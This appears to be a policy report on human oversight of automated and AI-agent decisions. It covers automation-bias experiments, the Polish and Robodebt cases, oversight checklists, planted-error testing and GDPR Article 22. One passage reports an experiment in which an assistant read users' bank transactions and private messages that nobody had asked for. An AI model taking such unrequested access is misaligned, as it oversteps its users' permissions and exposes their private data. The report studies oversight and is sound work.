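Organisations usually add a human overseer to catch wrong decisions, but the overseer can miss them and can also introduce new errors by overturning right decisions. Experiments with doctors, recruiters, bankers and programmers have found many errors of both kinds.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Some of the clearest evidence on automation bias comes from medicine and predates today's agents. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each one, a program they believed was AI suggested a category on the standard scale for breast images. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 incorrect.

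| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher.

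These percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the same people would have read the images without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But people would probably trust a product more if it was rarely wrong, so its few errors might be harder to catch.

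Wrong AI advice can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of mammogram readers in which AI failed to flag cancers. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Explaining a recommendation doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.299 with a wrong recommendation, and 0.262 when the wrong recommendation came with four details of the patient's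 history that supposedly supported it. The experiment can't establish that adding these details lowered the score, but clinicians did no better on average with the explanation than without it.

Correct recommendations hardly helped either. The clinicians averaged 0.384 with them, which was not significantly better than working alone. If they had accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, they would have scored 0.667. So they rejected many correct recommendations and still accepted some wrong ones. The clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning accepted the recommendations least often, and greater familiarity was associated with lower scores.

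### Recruiters and bankers who received biased advice

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

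The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan, which was then tripled, and decided how much to repay. These tasks measured the applicants' actual performance and trustworthiness. The professionals then chose between two applicants, twelve times. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the applicant they picked did well.

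One group of professionals chose without AI. A second group had grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third had grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time.

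The grades nevertheless changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who worked alone favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI reversed it. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low take-up as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Although they had been warned, the overseers lost money by rejecting advice and still accepted enough of it to discriminate. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is also part of the Commission, concludes that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

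Thirteen of the professionals later discussed the task in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out, which makes it hard to improve.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

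*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Performance fell in tasks that required a decision but improved in tasks that required creating something. Working together also reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and increased it when the AI was not.

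A person using AI can do better than they would without it but worse than the AI would alone, so the result doesn't mean that AI makes people worse at their jobs. But an organisation that adds a reviewer to a working system needs to know whether the reviewer makes its results more accurate. As systems get better, adding a reviewer becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone.

The average includes some successes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against defendants who never responded to a claim. The reviewers checked separate requirements, such as whether the defendant had agreed to the debt. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%.

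One likely reason is that the assistant cited passages, so reviewers could check a narrow question against a document, while radiologists have no passage to look up. But citations help only if people open them, and Mitchell and colleagues mention research in which users treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

How well overseers catch errors also depends on who they are and what procedure they follow. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to wrong advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% among the general public. Both rates are much lower than the radiologists' error rates. The tasks differed, so the gap with the radiologists could have several causes, but committing to an answer first probably made people less willing to abandon it.

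### People who oversee agents

People can at least consider advice before a decision is made, whereas an agent hands them finished work, and they have to decide whether anything in it needs a closer look.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, which made the problem obvious, and in the last two it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

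They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Visible failures made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

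Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of the time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. Software that measures reviewers' diligence by clicks and keystrokes could easily favor those who miss defects.

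A better display may make people faster without helping them catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, with 12 people each, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two.

The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Only twelve people took part, which is too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

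People can also feel in control when they aren't protecting themselves well. In Yan's experiment simulating a day of 18 actions, about a third of the people who approved each action separately let the assistant read their bank transactions, and the same share let it read private messages, though nobody had asked for either. Participants under all three permission systems reported feeling highly in control, including those whose own rules had protected them least.

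*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study it in real workplaces. People at work may care more about the result than paid participants do, and they also have deadlines, managers and targets.

### Job seekers in Poland and welfare recipients in Australia

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two such workplaces in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

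From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help each person got. An adviser supervised each classification and could change it.

In practice the advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the program. The way the program presented its output made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser could accept the program's category without effort, but overriding it meant finding the time, building a case without much information and risking trouble with the boss.

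Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on fortnightly income, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe money.

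Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. According to the EDPS, the staff had the understanding to override the system and, in theory, the power to do so. More training would therefore have done little, because the problem was the targets management set.

### Why reviewers let errors through

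In her 1983 paper on automation, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that, apart from the problem of fading skills, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator can't follow the system's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

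Automation bias is partly a reasonable habit that goes wrong. After fifty good results, checking the next one looks like a waste of time. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users, several of whom had deliberately stopped checking work they considered unimportant. Others realized only after something went wrong that they had stopped paying attention. Reviewers who see the system's answer first also tend to reason from it, which psychologists call anchoring.

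Lack of time can make review impossible even for a conscientious expert. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority gives the example of a person who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day, which means reading and analysing 21 pages a minute.

Employers influence reviewers even without giving orders. A reviewer can share the blame more easily for a mistake made by following the system than for one made by overriding it. The AEPD adds that an organisation's investment in a system can discourage staff from questioning it.

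The reviewer may still be blamed after a serious failure. The EDPS compares this to "pilot error" in aviation, a verdict that can hide poor training, bad controls or company pressure. It suggests asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle before asking why the controller missed one.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm. They assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies therefore fail to protect the public, yet still make an algorithm look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed system because an official will check it, and then hold the official responsible when it fails.

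Wilson and colleagues quote a critic who says human oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They call the commercial version "humanwashing", in which a company mentions a "human in the loop" to reassure customers without saying what the human does, much as other companies advertise green credentials.

Robodebt fits this argument well, since staff were nominally responsible for every notice. But an agency might have adopted the same system without any reviewers. The rule itself does harm only if it makes agencies more willing to use bad systems or less careful in building them. Such an effect is plausible but very hard to measure.

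Human overseers did catch some errors in these experiments. The programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects, and the reviewers of default judgments did better with help. The evidence supports the claim that nobody knows whether particular people can oversee a particular system until someone has tested it. Green's proposal, which is compatible with this, would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

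### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if four conditions hold, and the EDPS adopts these conditions in its guidance. If oversight fails because one of them is missing, an organisation can try to supply it.

| Condition | What it means | An example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The system lets the overseer stop or change a decision | A caretaker who must phone the software firm to change a setting |
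| Access to information | The overseer can understand and evaluate the decision | Polish advisers who couldn't tell whether a category fitted the client |
| Agency | The overseer is really free to use that power | Polish advisers whose managers banned overrides |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to prevent harm to the people affected | Robodebt staff who worked towards a target for notices |

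The table also shows why popular remedies disappoint. People with a stop button still need information to decide when to press it, and people given an explanation still need the freedom to act on it.

The four conditions are only a partial reply to Green, because they are necessary but not sufficient. The programmers who worked with the coding agent could change the code, read all of it and take their time, and their task was to meet every requirement. They seem to have satisfied all four conditions about as well as an ordinary employee ever will, but they still missed most of the silent defects. An organisation that meets the conditions has removed the known obstacles, but it still has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors.

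The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators, gives a longer list in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution names six factors:

- The overseer has effective control and no fear of repercussions.
- The overseer knows whether the job is to assess a finished decision, to respond to a recommendation, or to treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence among several.
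- The overseer knows the field, the system's limits and the risk of automation bias.
- The organisation provides enough time, a reasonable workload, usable information and colleagues to consult.
- The overseer steps in early enough to contest the decision or reduce its effects.
- The organisation evaluates overseers on how diligently they work and not on what they decide, and remains accountable for the outcome itself.

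Robodebt most obviously lacked the last factor. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of notices issued has a financial reason to approve them.

The resolution also limits what overseers may see. They need all the information relevant to the decision, but no other personal data. To check a formal notice to the tenant of flat 14, the property manager needs the rent ledger and any conclusion the agent drew about her absence, but not camera footage of her visitors.

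In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It turns several of these aims into arrangements an auditor could verify. Under the checklist, each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift, does no other work while reviewing, and takes a break after demanding cases. Reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risking reprisals. At least two people independently check decisions with legal effects and follow a set procedure if they disagree. The organisation also tests from time to time how well staff decide without the system.

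The checklist doesn't specify how many cases a shift should contain, and no single number would suit both parking fines and parole. But it is explicit that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into operation until it has dealt with the risks. The EDPS's position on this is close to Green's.

### One reviewer and a thousand decisions

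Suppose a landlord uses an agent to decide which tenants should receive a formal notice. Of 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, so 20 remain. The reviewer also overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 39 errors, 11 fewer than without a reviewer.

If the same reviewer overturns 38 of the correct decisions, 58 errors remain. The landlord's results are then worse than they would be with no review, even though the reviewer still catches 60% of the agent's mistakes.

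In general, let N be the number of decisions and E the number of errors among them. The reviewer corrects a share c of the errors and overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The number of errors left is then

E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × f.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they add. In this example, the reviewer breaks even at 30 wrongly overturned decisions, or about 3.2% of the 950 correct ones. Correct decisions far outnumber errors, so a small rise in f, the share of correct decisions overturned, can cancel out a high c, the share of errors caught.

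| Case | Errors by the agent | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer overturns 2% of correct decisions | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewer overturns 4% of correct decisions | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Better agent, reviewer overturns 2% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewer in the last row is as good as the one in the second, but the agent makes only 10 errors, and review more than doubles that number. The meta-analysis shows the same pattern: people improved the results of weaker systems and worsened those of stronger ones.

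Some errors are often worse than others, but a simple count weights them equally. Suppose all 50 of the agent's errors are notices to tenants who should not get one, and the 38 overturned decisions are justified notices that don't go out. The reviewer has saved 30 tenants from a wrongful threat to their home and delayed 38 justified notices. Most people would accept that trade, because the landlord can send the delayed notices next month. The landlord has to decide how much each kind of error matters before judging whether review is worthwhile.

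### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A real landlord doesn't know any of these numbers. The easiest one to collect is how often the reviewer overrides the agent, but it is misleading. In the example, the better reviewer overrides the agent 49 times and the worse one 68 times, so a manager who takes overrides as a sign of vigilance will prefer the worse reviewer.

A high rate of agreement with an automated system doesn't show how well reviewers catch its errors, because a good reviewer and a poor one can agree with it about equally often. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Neither that figure nor the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users shows how many errors the reviewers missed.

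The landlord can learn more by having an experienced colleague re-examine all 49 overrides without knowing who made them or why. The colleague would find that 30 were right and 19 wrong, but would not find the 20 errors the reviewer missed, because those are among the 951 approved decisions.

The landlord can estimate those by planting errors. Staff insert decisions they know to be wrong among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. The Global Privacy Assembly calls this "secret shopping", and the EDPS checklist recommends measuring both the accuracy and the speed of the response. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection. Software adds fictional dangerous objects to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed the object.

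If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of c is 60%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A test with ten planted errors would provide very little information about one person, though it could still identify a team that catches almost nothing.

The planted cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A notice for a million euros in unpaid rent only tests whether the reviewer is paying any attention. A better test would copy the mistake in flat 14 and include a recent thermostat reading that contradicts the agent's note. The tenants in these cases should be fictional, so that no real person receives a letter if the reviewer misses the error.

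Choosing how often to plant errors is harder. Planting fifty in one batch of 1,000 would double the error rate, and reviewers who keep finding errors look harder than they normally would. Spreading the same fifty over several months gives a more realistic result and may also keep reviewers alert, since the programmers' attention seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not when.

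Feedback probably makes the tests more useful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers saw the results of their first three solutions before they began the next three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before seeing those results and 51% afterwards, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

Planted errors can also do damage if a manager uses them only to find someone to blame. Reviewers who fear missing one can protect themselves by overturning anything that looks slightly odd. They will then score well on the test, but f will rise from 2% to 4% and tenants will face more errors than before. The landlord should therefore keep checking real overrides as well as planted errors. If reviewers still miss most of the planted errors after getting fewer cases and better information, the landlord has to repair the agent or stop using it for notices.

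## When the GDPR restricts decisions made without a human

Article 22, the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions, currently gives people the right "not to be subject" to a decision that a system makes entirely by itself, for example through profiling, if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It applies only when no person took a meaningful part in the decision. The GDPR does not set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

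An organisation that wants to let an agent act alone has to answer five questions:

1. Does the agent's output amount to a decision about a person?
2. Does that decision rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects?
4. Does an exception allow it?
5. Are the safeguards in place?

Article 22 doesn't apply if there is no decision, if a person really took part, or if the effects are minor. Otherwise the organisation needs both an exception and the safeguards.

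Article 22 can apply to some of an agent's actions and not to others. The AEPD describes agents as a means of processing data, and notes that one agent can serve several kinds of processing. Article 22 may not apply when the agent in the apartment block adjusts a tenant's radiator, but may apply when it writes to the same tenant.

### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete some allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection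 authority in the state of Hesse declined to take the matter further, so OQ sued. A court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court rejected SCHUFA's reading. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is poor.

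The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22 because it hadn't made the refusal. The bank would be covered but often couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling still allows an agency in SCHUFA's position to produce credit scores, but only if one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one.

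### Agents whose output others carry out

If an agent decides that a tenant should get a formal notice and a clerk prints and posts the letter, the decision is automated because the clerk decided nothing. This conclusion doesn't depend on the SCHUFA judgment.

A chain of two agents is not much harder to assess than a single agent if one company controls both. Suppose a company that owns a building uses one agent to label flats "abandoned" and another to send a notice to every tenant whose flat has that label. The company is responsible for the whole chain, so it makes little difference which agent made the decision.

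The judgment matters more when the agents belong to different companies. A tenant-screening firm might run an agent that rates rental applicants and sell the ratings to hundreds of landlords. If the landlords nearly always reject people with a low rating, the firm can't easily defend itself by saying that the landlords decide. This extrapolates from the judgment, which concerned a credit agency's probability value, not an agent's label or recommendation. But the Court's concern about a gap in protection applies just as well here, and perhaps better, since a landlord will usually know even less about how an agent reached its conclusion.

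The Court didn't define "draws strongly". In SCHUFA's case, the evidence was that refusal almost always followed a bad score. Such a high rate of agreement reasonably suggests dependence on the score but can't prove it. A landlord can better show that staff form their own view by keeping records of when and why they departed from the rating, and of how they handled ratings that turned out to be wrong.

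### What a person has to do to count

Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national data protection regulators, a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

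The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to turn this into practical advice in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025). The AP invited comments until 6 April and planned a revised version for later that year. The document groups its questions for organisations under four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance.

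The AP starts with what a person can add that an algorithm can't. An algorithm may flag an enormous amount as fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist appointment.

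An assessor can catch such errors only with information the algorithm lacked or did not use. The AP therefore asks whether assessors can add facts, correct the data or contact the person. If they have no room to judge which information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, a property manager has no such room if he sees only the agent's note that flat 14 is empty, but he does if he can also look up the latest thermostat reading or ring the tenant.

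The AP warns, however, that asking for further details can itself burden the person concerned, and that data minimisation still applies. It also accepts that assessors have their own biases, which can be a reason to use an algorithm for some factors.

Some pressures on assessors are hard to see in a job description. In one of the AP's examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and doubts their leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The assessor can disagree, but has only an impression to set against a precise number. In another example, an intermediary tells insurance claim assessors not to side with the policyholder too often. The AP considers that such interests may prevent meaningful intervention, even if the assessor reads every file.

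Dutch judges have applied a similar standard. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber had to prove that human intervention was meaningful, and employing reviewers was not enough. The court found that Uber had failed to prove this for three of the drivers, because nobody had heard their side and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

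### How serious the effects must be

Legal effects are changes to a person's rights or legal status, for example when a landlord ends a lease or an authority refuses a benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The test in the EDPB guidelines is whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines' passage on advertising adds that processing with little impact on most people may significantly affect vulnerable adults. This matters for decisions about heating, because a room at 15 degrees is a small inconvenience for a healthy, warmly dressed person but dangerous for a frail one.

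### Exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with serious effects only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

Regulators read "necessary" strictly. If an effective and less intrusive method exists, the controller can't rely on the contract. The guidelines accept that the volume of cases sometimes makes human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. Consent has to be free, so a tenant who must tick a box to get a flat has not validly consented.

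A controller that relies on a contract or consent must offer safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The rule is stricter for what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, and biometric data used to identify someone. Even if an exception applies, such as the decision being necessary for a contract, the decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

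An agent can come under this rule by accident, because it can infer sensitive data from readings that are not themselves sensitive. If the heating agent infers from low electricity use and a pharmacy delivery that the tenant of flat 14 is ill, it has created health data. If it then turned up her heating for that reason, it would be using sensitive data, even though the change was meant to help her. A system that keeps every occupied or possibly occupied flat warm avoids the problem, because it doesn't need to infer who is ill.

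### Heating, a visitor and a notice

The tests produce different results for three things the agent does in the apartment block.

| Question | Lowering the heating | Refusing a visitor | Sending an arrears letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision about a person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes | Yes, unless a tenant or the caretaker answers the door | Yes, if the agent sends it or the manager only clicks |
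| Are the effects serious? | Usually not, but possibly for a sick tenant | Usually not for a courier | Not for a reminder, but yes for a formal notice |
| Is there an exception? | Perhaps the lease, which is doubtful | Probably none | Perhaps the lease, which is doubtful |

Lowering the heating is harmless if the flat is empty but may be serious if the tenant is in bed with flu. The agent lacks this information, and its guess was wrong, so the owner can't sort its decisions into serious and minor ones as they arise. The lease is a weak basis for an exception, because the owner can heat a flat without guessing whether anyone is in it. It is safer to limit what the agent can do, for example with the 17-degree floor, so that none of its adjustments could seriously affect anyone.

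Article 22 probably doesn't help the man with the parcel, because the refusal only delays him by a few minutes. If it did affect him seriously, the owner would struggle to justify automating the decision. He has no contract with the owner and hasn't consented, so only a law could authorise it, and a private landlord is unlikely to find one. Article 22 therefore protects bystanders better than tenants in this respect, but only when a decision affects them seriously, which it rarely does.

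When the visitor is a replacement nurse, the agent's decision may affect the tenant upstairs most. If the agent checked the visitor against the tenant's list of expected callers, it used her data too, and she could argue that it made a decision about her. If the door used face recognition, the rule on sensitive data would also apply, and a visitor whose only alternative is to stay outside can't freely consent. A bell that lets the tenant open the door solves most of these problems because she then makes the decision.

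Of the two arrears letters, only the formal notice has legal effects. The owner could argue that collecting rent is part of performing the lease, but under the strict reading automation is hardly necessary for that, because a building with sixty flats produces few formal notices and a manager could read them all. The manager should see the ledger and the agent's conclusion about her absence, be free to ring her, and be able to cancel the notice. Otherwise the notice probably remains an automated decision, even if he signs it.

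### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. If it is a prohibition, the owner breaks the law with the first automated notice that no exception covers, even if no tenant objects. If it is a right, the notice is lawful until a tenant objects, so tenants who don't know that an agent wrote to them lose the protection.

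The wording and placement of the text favour the second reading. The text uses the word "right" and appears in the chapter on the rights of data subjects, next to the right to object to data processing. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued for this view in a 2021 article in *International Data Privacy Law*.

The structure of the article suggests instead that it prohibits such decisions by default, because an exception for explicit consent would make little sense if automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected. The regulators' guidelines treat the rule as a general prohibition, and in the SCHUFA judgment the Court called it a prohibition in principle, which a person does not need to invoke. That was one step in the Court's reasoning and not the question the Wiesbaden court had asked, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on the opposite view today.

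### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, may soon change the wording of Article 22. The European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. As of December 2026, it is not yet law, and the current Article 22 still applies.

The Commission would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a decision with serious effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the three situations that are exceptions today. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision ("regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise").

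The member states have gone back and forth on changing Article 22. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise between governments appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft dated 22 June, again includes amendments to the article. It appears to restore the "right not to be subject" while keeping the Commission's main point about contracts. Its preamble says that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it, and that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

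Governments agreed their final position on 21 October, and the wording may have changed again by then. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects Parliament to settle its own position in February. Negotiations can't begin until it does, and members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In June, a joint draft report by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

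In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to workplace cases that had ended in successful claims or enforcement. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. The company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with the drivers, even though a person could have done the job.

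That change is real but limited. Uber would still have had to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, and the drivers would have kept the right to human intervention and to contest the result. For the apartment block, the change would mainly affect when a person reviews a notice. Today the owner can hardly automate formal notices under the contract exception, so a person has to look at each one before it goes out. Under the new rule, the owner could try to let the agent send them and offer a human review to any tenant who asks. Tenants who don't understand the letter, or are too ill to open it, would probably not ask for a review.

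In a position paper on the GDPR changes as a whole, EDRi (2026) argues that lawmakers should drop some of them entirely because they would undermine core elements of the law. The Commission's proposed wording for Article 22 sounds more permissive than the current wording. But it is clearer on the old dispute over whether the article prohibits decisions made without a human or gives people a right to object to them, because "only where" leaves little room for the idea that a person has to object first. If the final text keeps the governments' return to the word "right", the dispute will continue.

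Other parts of the June draft affect people who want to challenge a decision. An organisation could refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge a fee for it, if the person abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers might try to use this against workers who are gathering evidence for a dispute. Organisations would have to notify regulators only of data breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of the current 72.

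### Why the presence of a human is a weak test

Critics object that Article 22 depends much more on whether a person took part in a decision than on whether the decision was good. An organisation can take a decision outside the article's scope by adding a reviewer with enough time, information and authority, whether or not the reviewer catches errors. The programmers who checked a coding agent's work had all three and still missed most of the silent defects.

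Adding a human reviewer can take away some of the affected person's rights. Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent send notices without review, under a valid exception to Article 22's restriction. The tenant can then demand human intervention, give her side and contest the notice under Article 22. If a manager instead studies each notice for 90 seconds before it is sent, and this counts as meaningful human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply. The tenant then can't use it to contest the notice, even if the manager made the same mistake as the agent. She still has her rights under tenancy law and her other data protection rights.

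The AP also warns against focusing only on the process of human intervention, because the decision itself may be unethical however carefully someone reviews it. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision among the threats agents pose.

In defence of the rule, the Uber and SCHUFA judgments show that courts look at what people do with a system's output. The threshold also gives a company a reason to involve somebody with real authority, which it might not otherwise pay for. But the rule stops applying once this person is involved, so it can't be the only protection. Other duties in the GDPR still apply.

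### Duties that apply either way

Under Article 25, a controller must build data protection into a system, both when choosing it and while running it. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each purpose. The measures required depend on cost, the state of the art and the risks. The duty applies to both radiator adjustments and formal notices, whether or not a person approves them.

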